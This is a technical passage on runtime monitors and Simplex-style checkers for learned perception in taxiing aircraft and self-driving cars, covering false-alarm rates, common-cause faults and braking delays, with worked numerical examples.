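Engineers add a monitor to detect when a vehicle has left the conditions in which the learned component's error bounds hold. The monitor checks many times a second whether the component can be trusted. It can examine the component's inputs, internal activations or outputs, or the state of the whole system.

### Four places to look

Suppose a network estimates the gap to the obstacle from camera images. An input monitor compares each new image with the network's training images. The simplest monitors measure brightness, contrast or noise. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) finds that these measurements are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting subtler changes, such as a dog on the road when the network's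 training categories did not include dogs.

More elaborate input monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained only on familiar images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* combines such networks with conformal anomaly detection, which sets the alarm threshold much as conformal prediction sets an error limit. If engineers have 999 calibration images, and only four have a reconstruction error at least as large as that of a new image, the new image gets a p-value of (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. As long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, at most 0.1% of them get a p-value of 0.001 or less. Engineers can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, but not the detection rate, which depends on what the unfamiliar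 images look like.

Input monitors need no access to the network, so a separate team can build them. Without that access, however, they cannot show how the network processes an image. Ferreira and colleagues consider them effective when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliably correct under those conditions.

An activation monitor examines the network's hidden layers. In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so the monitor can store which neurons were active (positive) for each training image and raise an alarm if a new image produces a pattern unlike the stored ones. A layer of 100 neurons requires only 100 bits per image. The monitor can detect when the network processes an ordinary-looking image in an unusual way, but it misses errors that occur with a familiar pattern. According to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers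 and methods work best on different datasets, and there are no agreed guidelines for choosing between them.

An output monitor checks the network's results against fixed limits, earlier results or other measurements. The innovation test, for example, checks for sudden jumps in the estimated gap. A monitor can also raise an alarm if a pedestrian appears and disappears in successive frames. For classifiers, the check that takes the least computation uses the network's own confidence. According to the survey, this is promising for detecting unfamiliar images but less so for detecting errors. Raw confidence scores are also often too high.

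Most output checks miss a steady, plausible error, such as the constant 2 m offset described earlier. A laser scanner could expose the offset, but it would be little help in checking whether the network was right to classify an object as a pedestrian.

A system-state monitor tests whether the vehicle itself is in danger, for example with the rule d ≥ v²/10. It can catch problems in any component, including a planner that makes a bad decision from a correct estimate, and it ignores errors that have no effect on safety. But it needs a trustworthy estimate of the state, and it reacts late. At 10 m/s, an input monitor might detect fog when the obstacle is still 100 m away. A state monitor that lets the vehicle hold its speed until the obstacle is 11 m away would intervene about 9 s later.

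### The taxiing aircraft

Cofer's taxiing demonstration used monitors in several of these positions. The learned component came from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

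#### Failures without monitors

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails when nothing supervises it. In a flight simulator, they varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading, up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 s and stay there for the rest of the 30 s run.

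In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the steering controller had not caused the failures.

Some of the causes were easy to find. The network performed badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 m along the runway, where a crossing runway obscured the markings and the aircraft veered off completely.

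Another failure was harder to explain. On clear days, the network did very well at noon but poorly between two and three in the afternoon, although the images were still bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they reran the simulations without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

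They then retrained the network on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions. One version used randomly chosen conditions, and another used conditions spread more evenly over the range.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

Retraining removed the failures linked to time of day and clouds, but the best version still left the runway about once in 170 runs, which is far too often for an aircraft without further protection.

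Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for failures by working backwards from the runway's edges, 10 m on either side of the centreline. They generated a camera image for each of about a million combinations of position and heading, recorded the resulting steering command, and calculated which states would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway. They then repeated the calculation for a network that made no errors. The real network had additional unsafe states, mainly near the edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera image shows only a small part of the runway, so the network's estimates are especially poor where the aircraft has least room to recover.

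#### Three estimates and three commands

Collins Aerospace, Cofer's company, built its runtime assurance system around Boeing's taxiing platform. The system's three conventional monitors all estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but their errors grow in different ways.

The GPS monitor adds up the sideways velocity from the satellite receiver. The selector uses this estimate by default, but small velocity errors accumulate, so an error of 0.05 m/s becomes 1.5 m after 30 s. The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. Its estimate resets the GPS monitor's position, and the selector uses it directly if the satellite signal is lost or the GPS error becomes larger than the vision error. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two and integrates measured acceleration. An acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² would put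 it 1.5 m off after about 12 s, so it is usable only for short periods when both other monitors are unavailable.

These monitors can be useful even if they are less accurate than the network. A monitor with an error of up to 3 m cannot keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but it can keep the aircraft on a runway whose edges are 10 m from the centreline if it intervenes when the estimated distance reaches 4 m. The true distance is then at most 7 m, which leaves at least 3 m for stopping. This partly answers Cofer's question of whether a monitor can be simpler than the component it checks. The approach is less promising for a car that has to recognise pedestrians, because satellites and inertial sensors give no information about them.

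The selected estimate determines whether the aircraft receives a "normal", "slow" or "halt" command. The decision depends on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now. Suppose it is travelling at 5 m/s, heading 10° away from the centreline, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways on the way. At 2.5 m/s, it needs only 3.1 m and drifts 0.5 m. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. The designers wanted the "slow" command partly because they had to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

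Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. In Cofer's design, it helps determine when the aircraft can recover from a temporary "slow" or "halt" command.

The team deliberately used poorly trained networks in the tests. Besides running the morning-trained network in the afternoon, they ran one at noon that had been trained only on afternoon images. The monitors again intervened, ordering the aircraft to slow down or stop because of its predicted distance from the centreline. Formal proofs showed that the selector and the command logic followed their specifications, but such proofs do not make the estimates accurate. Repeating Fremont and colleagues' 4,000 runs with the monitors on would show how many runway departures they prevent.

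#### Switching to another network

Instead of slowing down, a system can switch to another network. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a monitor that can switch between two networks trained for the same task. One network has a small bias when the aircraft is on one side of the centreline. The other does better on that side but makes large errors far out on the opposite side. Engineers use simulations to find which network works better in which conditions, then turn the results into rules for the monitor. If neither network is good enough, a verified fallback takes over, as in the ASTM standard's design.

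Letting the monitor choose between networks keeps the aircraft moving in more situations, but the monitor has to choose using the aircraft's own signals rather than its true position. If those signals place the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline, the monitor may choose the worse network.

### From taxiing to collision avoidance

In 2022, Cofer and his colleagues reported a flight test of a neural network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the test. The test aircraft received the other aircraft's position by radio. When a collision threatened, the network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The runtime assurance system predicted the other aircraft's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan. It checked whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart and selected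 a plan.

Like Black-Box Simplex, this design checks a whole plan before the aircraft executes it. The taxiing monitors mostly responded to the network's errors only after they affected the aircraft's position or predicted path. Checking plans gives an earlier warning, but only if the prediction of the other aircraft's movements is right. In an earlier outline of the project, the safety goal explicitly depended on assumptions about how the other traffic would behave.

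The demonstration covered encounters from different directions, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. In another case, the system replanned to extend the period it could assess. Cofer describes how the system worked but doesn't give separation distances or the number of rejected plans, so readers can't judge how well it performed.

His team also analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a program that can prove properties of neural networks. As expected, the network always turned away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. But it did not turn away when another aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance the analysis considered. A few test flights could easily miss such a case, so engineers can use this kind of analysis to choose which situations to test the monitor in.

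### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful errors

Input and activation monitors detect unfamiliarity, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. For safety, it matters more whether the network is making a harmful error.

An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. Suppose developers trained the vehicle's network only on summer images, and it now encounters snow. A dark lorry stands out against the snow, and the network estimates the gap to within half a metre. An input monitor would correctly classify the image as unfamiliar, but braking would be unnecessary. Fremont and colleagues found a similar case when they added artificial tyre marks to the runway. The marks changed the image but had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so the researchers dropped them from the study.

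A harmful error can also occur on a familiar input. The retrained versions of TaxiNet were trained on images from the whole length of the runway, including the crossing. The difficult stretch was about 150 m of a possible 2,000 m, so it should have supplied about 7.5% of the training images. The evenly trained version still handled the crossing badly. An input monitor that compared new images with the training images would probably not have flagged the crossing.

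Even an actual error may be harmless. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the network estimates a gap of 63 m instead of 60 m, the vehicle has plenty of time to correct it. At a true gap of 10.5 m, the same 3 m error could cause a collision. Chakraborty and Bansal make the same point about a fast drone, for which an error near a wall is far more dangerous than the same error in an empty corridor. In a study by He and Schumann, both networks performed satisfactorily in the complete taxiing system because the steering controller could tolerate their errors.

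The distinction affects how researchers should test monitors. In a common test, researchers train a network on one collection of images, then add a second collection with different categories. The monitor scores well if it can tell the two collections apart. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should score it on whether it detects the network's wrong predictions. The best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is right about 91% of the time. A monitor that perfectly separated ImageNet from all other images would still accept the roughly 9% of ImageNet images that this classifier gets wrong.

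The survey reaches no firm conclusion about which monitors work best, because researchers use different tests and get conflicting results. In an earlier comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers. Tests on stored images can also give overly optimistic results. The survey cites a study in which simulations of a complete system revealed safety violations that tests of the network alone had missed. Ferreira and colleagues think combining several monitors is promising, but engineers still have to work out which combination suits their system.

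### Checking a landing with geometry

Some networks estimate their own uncertainty, and the adaptive filters described earlier use these estimates to widen their safety margins. But a network can give a low uncertainty estimate and still be badly wrong on an image unlike its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the network's output with the known shape of the runway.

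The landing system uses a method adapted from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. If it receives a fifth, it can check whether all the signals agree. In the landing system, the runway's corners take the place of the satellites.

The network locates the four corners in a camera image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these coordinates, giving less weight to uncertain ones. From this estimate, it calculates where the corners should appear in the image. It rejects the result if the residuals, which are the differences between the calculated and predicted corners, are too large for the predicted uncertainties.

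Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for checking whether the coordinates are consistent. The check divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation and sums the squares. If the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It then exceeds a threshold c with probability exp(−c/2), so a threshold of 13.8 gives false alarms in 0.1% of images.

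Valentin and colleagues trained the system on 10,093 images of landing approaches and tested it on another 1,261. Its average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the underlying network, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for a more conventional design. The system processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

The integrity check was tested on a simulated mistake that the network sometimes makes, placing the far end of the runway much too close. In the test, the far end was 184 m from its correct position. No aircraft position could explain the resulting combination of near and far corners, so the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. This result is convincing for one large fault, but it does not show how well the check detects smaller ones.

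The predicted uncertainties also have to be about right. The researchers found them slightly too small and suggested increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. Without this correction, the squared residuals would be about 1.44 times as large as they should be, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold of 13.8 would rise from 0.1% to exp(−13.8/2.88), or about 0.8%. At 30 images a second, there would be a false alarm about every 4 s instead of every 33 s. Uncertainties that are too large cause fewer false alarms but make the check less sensitive to real faults.

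The more serious limitation is that the check can miss errors shared by all the corners. If the network identifies the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, an aircraft position slightly to one side of the true one fits them perfectly, so the residuals are close to zero and the check accepts the result. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. Their tests also used images already cropped to contain the runway, so they do not cover failures to find the runway.

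### How many alarms are real

A monitor can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 frames. The monitor detects 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of good frames. In a million frames, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
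| Dangerous error | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good frame | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so the 1,000 false alarms occur every 100 s on average. The monitor still misses five dangerous errors in that time.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the network fails. In fog, where the network might make a dangerous error in one of every 100 frames, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Improving the network therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even though the vehicle becomes safer.

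A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more dangerous errors. If it lowered the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, about 38% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss 40 of every 100 dangerous errors instead of five.

Engineers could also require alarms in two successive frames. If the frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in a million frames and still detect 90% of the errors that last for two frames. But successive frames look almost the same, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If 90% of false alarms continued into the next frame, 900 would remain, and again only about 9% of alarms would be real. The vehicle would also react 0.1 s later.

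Published results can hide how often a monitor would raise false alarms. One common measure is the monitor's detection rate when it accepts 95% of valid inputs and so rejects the other 5%. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every 2 s on average. With one dangerous error in 10,000 frames, only about 0.2% of alarms would be real, even with a detection rate of 95%.

If every alarm triggered full braking, passengers would find even the 0.1% rate unbearable. A milder response, like the "slow" command in the taxiing system, makes false alarms easier to tolerate. Suppose each alarm reduces the vehicle's speed from 10 m/s to 7 m/s for 5 s, and a false alarm occurs every 100 s. Each false alarm then delays the vehicle by only about 1.5 s. At 7 m/s the vehicle needs 4.9 m to stop instead of 10 m, which gives the other monitors more time to check whether the alarm is real.

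## Faults shared by the checker and the learned component

The third premise of the containment argument is that the checker does not fail together with the learned component. A common-cause fault is a single cause that makes both fail at once, such as low sun blinding a camera they share.

### Three kinds of independence

Engineers can give a second obstacle detector different code, a different sensor or a different physical principle of measurement. Each change removes some shared faults and leaves others.

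| What differs | Fault that should affect only one detector | Fault that can still affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programming error | Dirt on a shared lens |
| Sensor | Cracked lens | Darkness, if both sensors are cameras |
| Physical principle | Darkness, if one sensor is a camera and the other a lidar | Dense fog |

A lidar is a scanner that measures how long its own laser pulses take to return, so it also works in the dark.

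*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that running identical copies of a whole system protects it against random failures, such as a broken computer, but not against errors in the algorithm, because every copy contains them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where software faults shared by all copies are the main concern about common-cause failure and diverse designs are the established defence.

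Separately written programs can also share a fault if they learned from the same data. If the training images didn't include an overturned lorry, both programs may miss one. A camera and a lidar use different physical principles, but if both feed the same fusion program, one error in that program can corrupt both measurements.

### The cost of a shared cause

If two detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. But if 5% of the first detector's misses occur in conditions that also blind the second, both will miss about 1 in 20,000 (0.001 × 0.05), which is 50 times as many. The other 95% of the first detector's misses add only about one joint miss per million obstacles.

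Improving the second detector hardly lowers the joint miss rate if the improvement doesn't cover the conditions that make both detectors fail. If engineers reduce the second detector's misses to 1 in 10,000 but do nothing about those conditions, the joint rate stays at about 1 in 20,000, so half of the second detector's remaining misses coincide with misses by the first.

Showing that the shared part is small takes a lot of data. Suppose the second detector catches every obstacle that the first one misses during testing. Engineers need 59 unrelated misses by the first detector to be 95% confident that the shared part is below 5%, which takes about 59,000 obstacles. Even a shared part of 0.1% would double the joint rate to 2 in a million, and showing that it is below that level takes about 3,000 misses and 3 million obstacles.

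Bloomfield and colleagues give an example with two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time. If heavy rain blinded both cameras at once and caused a third of each one's misses, both would miss a vehicle about 6% of the time. They ask for evidence of independence, and for worst-case figures where possible, because the miss rate depends on conditions such as weather and time of day.

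Voting has the same weakness. With five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if a type of object was missing from the training data, the sensors may all fail to identify it, and the majority is then wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that engineers who cannot show full independence should instead justify a certain level of dependence and include it in the calculation.

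### A detector with a proven limit

Engineers can use a detector that contains no neural network for the narrow task of checking whether something is in the vehicle's way. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first reduces the task to what collision avoidance requires. The detector must give the distance to the obstacle, with a limit on how far it may overestimate that distance, and the line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. It does not have to identify the type of obstacle.

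They analysed an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the lowest beams hit the road and higher ones hit whatever stands on it. The algorithm calculates the slope between each measured point and the point below it. On a flat road this slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

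The basic proof assumes a vertical obstacle on flat ground. If two beams hit the obstacle, the slope changes from 0° on the road to some angle α at the first point on the obstacle, then to 90° at the second. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, so the algorithm detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on α. If the last point on the road is 1 m in front of the obstacle, a beam that hits 20 cm above the ground gives an α of 11.3°, which is enough for detection. A beam that hits at 10 cm gives 5.7°, and the algorithm classifies the obstacle as road.

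The beams spread out with distance, so obstacles further away have to be taller. A straight line gives a simple, cautious limit: the algorithm detects every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b. The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in the slope of the road and small distance errors. Their results still require three conditions:

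- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a measurable signal. This can fail in fog, rain, dust or smoke, or on surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 m, the lidar they considered needs a width of about 17 cm.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The complete algorithm also groups points and removes false detections, and an error in either step could delete an obstacle that the proven step had found.

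The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, counted frame by frame. An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had correctly detected 7,402 of them and possibly missed 163. The researchers inspected these 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes in successive frames, which left no missed obstacles. The result supports the proof in clear weather, but it provides little evidence about common-cause faults, because the researchers did not run a learned detector on the same scenes and count the obstacles that both missed.

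### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex uses this detector in a checker. Lui Sha and its other designers chose to target missed obstacles after reviewing investigation reports on four fatal crashes. In three, the automated system had not detected a truck or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her.

The checker compares the obstacles the lidar detector finds with those the learned system finds. If the learned system has missed one, the checker calculates where that obstacle could be while the vehicle brakes to a stop. If the vehicle's planned path crosses that area, the checker commands full braking.

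The detection limit also gives a maximum safe speed. The distance covered during the computing delay L plus the braking distance must fit within the distance D at which detection is certain, after subtracting any safety margin. With braking a, the condition vL + v²/(2a) = D gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Suppose k is 0.005 and b is 0.1 m for the lidar on the example vehicle. The lidar then detects every obstacle at least 40 cm high within 60 m. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, the vehicle may travel at up to 24 m/s. At that speed, it covers 2.4 m during the delay and 57.6 m while braking.

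Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. A vehicle that could brake at 7.5 m/s² approached a stationary car, and the researchers removed the car from the learned detector's output before the checker received it. The formula gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, from which the vehicle could stop in about 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams were too widely spaced to guarantee that it would detect the car's 75 cm high rear from much further away than that.

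In 2,400 runs with initial speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and distances of 10 to 100 m, they compared this case with normal driving and with a vehicle that braked fully from the start. Up to the speed limit, the checker did as well as immediate full braking. Above that limit, the vehicle collided more often, because the lidar might detect the car too late. The limit assumes a computing delay of 0.01 s. The worst measured times for the detector and the fault logic add up to about 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s.

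The guarantee covers only obstacles that the learned system misses, so it does not cover a learned planner that responds badly to a detected obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The checker brakes if the learned system does not detect the deer. Once the learned system detects it, the checker releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the deer. It does so because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the checker cannot determine which is worse.

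The checker's detector has different code and a different operating principle from a camera-based network, but it can still fail in the same weather. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 75 m shrinks to 7.5 m in haze, which limits the example vehicle to 8.2 m/s. In dense fog, the range shrinks to 0.75 m. The beams of the main lidar in the Waymo data first hit the road 6.7 m from the sensor, so they would no longer reach it and the detection proof would not apply. A camera would also see little. The vehicle therefore has to recognise the fog and slow down or stop, but Perception Simplex relies on other systems to recognise it.

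### Letting the checker use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked car in the next lane. The learned system can supply this information, but safety engineers normally keep unverified outputs out of the checker because they can introduce faults. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which they consider it acceptable for the checker to use such outputs.

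In this design, the checker and the learned planner exchange information. If a proposed action fails the check, the checker sends the planner information about the safety limits it would break, such as the obstacle's position. The planner can then propose another action. If that also fails, the checker brakes. This exchange does not weaken the guarantee, because the checker still tests every action before the vehicle carries it out.

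Passing information from the learned system to the checker is riskier. The researchers represent the software as a graph in which each function can pass faults to the functions that use its output. They then classify functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector:

- **Independent functions** neither feed the obstacle detector nor use its output. The checker may use them. If the obstacle detector fails but the independent function works, the system is as safe as Perception Simplex.
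- **Upstream functions** feed the obstacle detector, for example by preparing the camera images. The checker may not use them, because one fault could then disable both the detector and the checker.
- **Downstream functions** use the obstacle detector's output, as a planner does. The design excludes them because they would create a loop, which the proof does not cover. The researchers leave this case to future work.

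The design treats lane detection as independent. When the lidar detects an obstacle that the learned component missed, the checker brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane and only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane. It ignores obstacles further to the side.

The design is less safe than Perception Simplex if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous action directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a checker, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also disables the checker. When both functions fail, the probability of a dangerous action is:

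| Design | Formula | Example: f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.52 |
| No checker | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and accept it in return for fewer unnecessary stops. But in this example, the checker loses most of its benefit once both functions have failed. The overall risk depends on how often they fail together, and a shared cause makes joint failures more frequent.

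#### Experiments

The main experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, with a neural network called TransFuser++ as the learned driver. The researchers recorded its actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. They ran each of three systems ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Next lane: collisions per run | Next lane: routes completed |
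|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0% | 0 | 70% |

With the obstacle in the vehicle's lane, both checkers prevented every collision, but neither completed the route because emergency braking stopped the vehicle in every run. With the obstacle in the next lane, lane information raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7. Each system had only ten runs, but if both designs were equally likely to finish, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 2% of such comparisons. Completed runs took about 15 s both with lane information and under Perception Simplex, compared with 10.5 s for the learned driver alone.

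TransFuser++ cannot take the checker's limits into account and replan, so the researchers tested replanning in a different simulator, nuPlan. There, the vehicle got past an obstacle in its lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. In the successful runs, the planner began a lane change before the vehicle reached the point where the checker would have braked. The researchers give no results for the same planner without the checker's information, so the test does not show how much the information helped. They leave testing both directions of communication in one system to future work.

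### Are the lane and obstacle outputs independent?

In the CARLA experiments, TransFuser++ produced both the lane and the obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues classify these outputs as independent because neither feeds the other, but their definition does not exclude a shared source. If the outputs share some network layers, a fault in those layers can make the network miss an obstacle and misplace the lane boundary at the same time. The fault then reaches the checker through the lane output, even though the rule against upstream functions is meant to prevent this.

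The researchers reply that a vehicle needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. If lane detection fails, the vehicle could drift into oncoming traffic with either design, so neither guarantee covers this case. They also say using the lane output adds no new failure modes.

Their reply holds for the formal guarantee, but the two designs can behave differently outside it. Suppose the example vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 15 m ahead in its lane. The network misses the obstacle and misplaces the lane boundary, so the obstacle appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex brakes and stops the vehicle in time. Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle. If the vehicle then decelerates at 0.5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 9.2 m/s.

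The experiments cannot show how often this would happen. Replaying recorded actions simulates a missed obstacle but leaves the lane output and the checker's lidar data intact, and the researchers assume correct lane boundaries throughout. They defend this method on the grounds that it exposes all three systems to the same fault, so any difference in the results comes from the checker's design. That makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes common-cause faults. Engineers could measure these faults by running the network on recordings of difficult weather and unusual roads and counting how often lane errors coincide with missed obstacles.

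The researchers also assume that all sensors work correctly, and they leave sensor failures to other methods. This assumption excludes an important common-cause fault, a lidar failure, which could affect both the learned driver and the checker because both use lidar data.

A further assumption, inherited from Perception Simplex, is that obstacles do not move. The researchers say the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, since these leave the vehicle more room to stop. It therefore covers traffic ahead on a motorway with a barrier between the two directions, but not a car that cuts in from the next lane or an oncoming vehicle. The example vehicle needs 10 m and 2 s to stop from 10 m/s. In that time an oncoming car at the same speed covers 20 m, so the vehicle would have to start braking 30 m away instead of 10 m.

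### When an attacker causes the fault

The figure of 1 in 20,000 describes how often shared conditions occur by chance, but an attacker can create one on purpose. If the checker and the learned component use the same sensor, one manipulation may cause errors in both, and the joint miss rate during the attack can approach 100%, however low it is in normal traffic. The attack may also go unnoticed, because a checker that looks for disagreement raises no alarm when both detectors make the same error.

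Giving the checker different code from the learned component helps against some attacks. Bansal and colleagues argue that specially designed objects can confuse a neural network in ways that are hard to predict, while a geometric detector has physical limits, such as a minimum height. A pattern that confuses a network does not change the shape of the object it is on. The researchers therefore expect the two detectors together to be harder to deceive, though they have not tested this. The geometric detector also depends on genuine lidar signals, and the analysis of Perception Simplex explicitly excludes attacks that feed false signals to the lidar.

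If a second sensor works on a different physical principle, an attacker has to produce matching false evidence for both sensors at the same time and place. The benefit depends on what the checker does when the sensors disagree. An attacker who deceives only one sensor can stop the vehicle if the checker brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, and can hide a real obstacle if the checker brakes only when both do.

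## Whether the override comes in time and does good

A checker can correctly reject a dangerous command and still fail to prevent an accident. Its override may reach the brakes too late, which would make the fourth premise of the containment argument false, or the fallback itself may do harm, which would make the second premise false.

### From detection to braking

Several steps take time between the moment a hazard becomes detectable and the moment the vehicle slows down:

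- The sensor takes its next reading, and the checker starts its next check.
- The checker computes its verdict.
- The verdict travels to the computer that controls the brakes.
- If several modules send commands, an arbitration rule decides which one the brakes follow.
- The brakes build up force.

At 10 m/s, the example vehicle moves 1 m closer to the obstacle with every 0.1 s of delay. Suppose it is 10 m away, exactly its stopping distance, when the checker detects the danger.

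| Delay | Gap when braking starts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 9 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 8 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 6 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 1 s | 0 m | 10 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first 0.1 s adds the most.

If a delay has a known limit, engineers can allow for it by adding the distance travelled in that time to the switching distance. Suppose computation and communication take 0.05 s, arbitration takes 0.05 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond. With up to 0.1 s of waiting for the next check, the total is up to 0.4 s, and the vehicle may hold 10 m/s only until the gap shrinks to 14 m, instead of 11 m. The delay lengthens the stopping distance proportionally more at low speed, since 0.4 s adds 2 m to 2.5 m at 5 m/s and 12 m to 90 m at 30 m/s.

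Brakes that build up force gradually have a similar effect. If braking rises steadily from zero to full over 0.4 s, the stopping distance from 10 m/s increases by almost 2 m, about as much as a pure delay of 0.2 s would add.

No margin is certain to cover a delay that has no known limit, and neural networks often have such delays. Nesti and colleagues explain that developers of deep-learning software and graphics processors aim for a good average speed rather than a guaranteed worst case, and that several networks running on one processor slow each other down.

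### Keeping the checker on schedule

Nesti and colleagues built a system in which the checker's timing should not depend on the network's. The checker and the network run on the same computer board but in separate domains. A hypervisor, a program that runs directly on the hardware beneath the operating systems, gives each domain its own processor cores, memory and devices, and controls how the domains exchange data.

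The "rich" domain runs the network under Linux, and the design treats both the network and Linux as untrustworthy. The "safe" domain reads the safety-critical sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and drives the motors. The network can therefore influence the motors only through the monitor.

#### The pendulum

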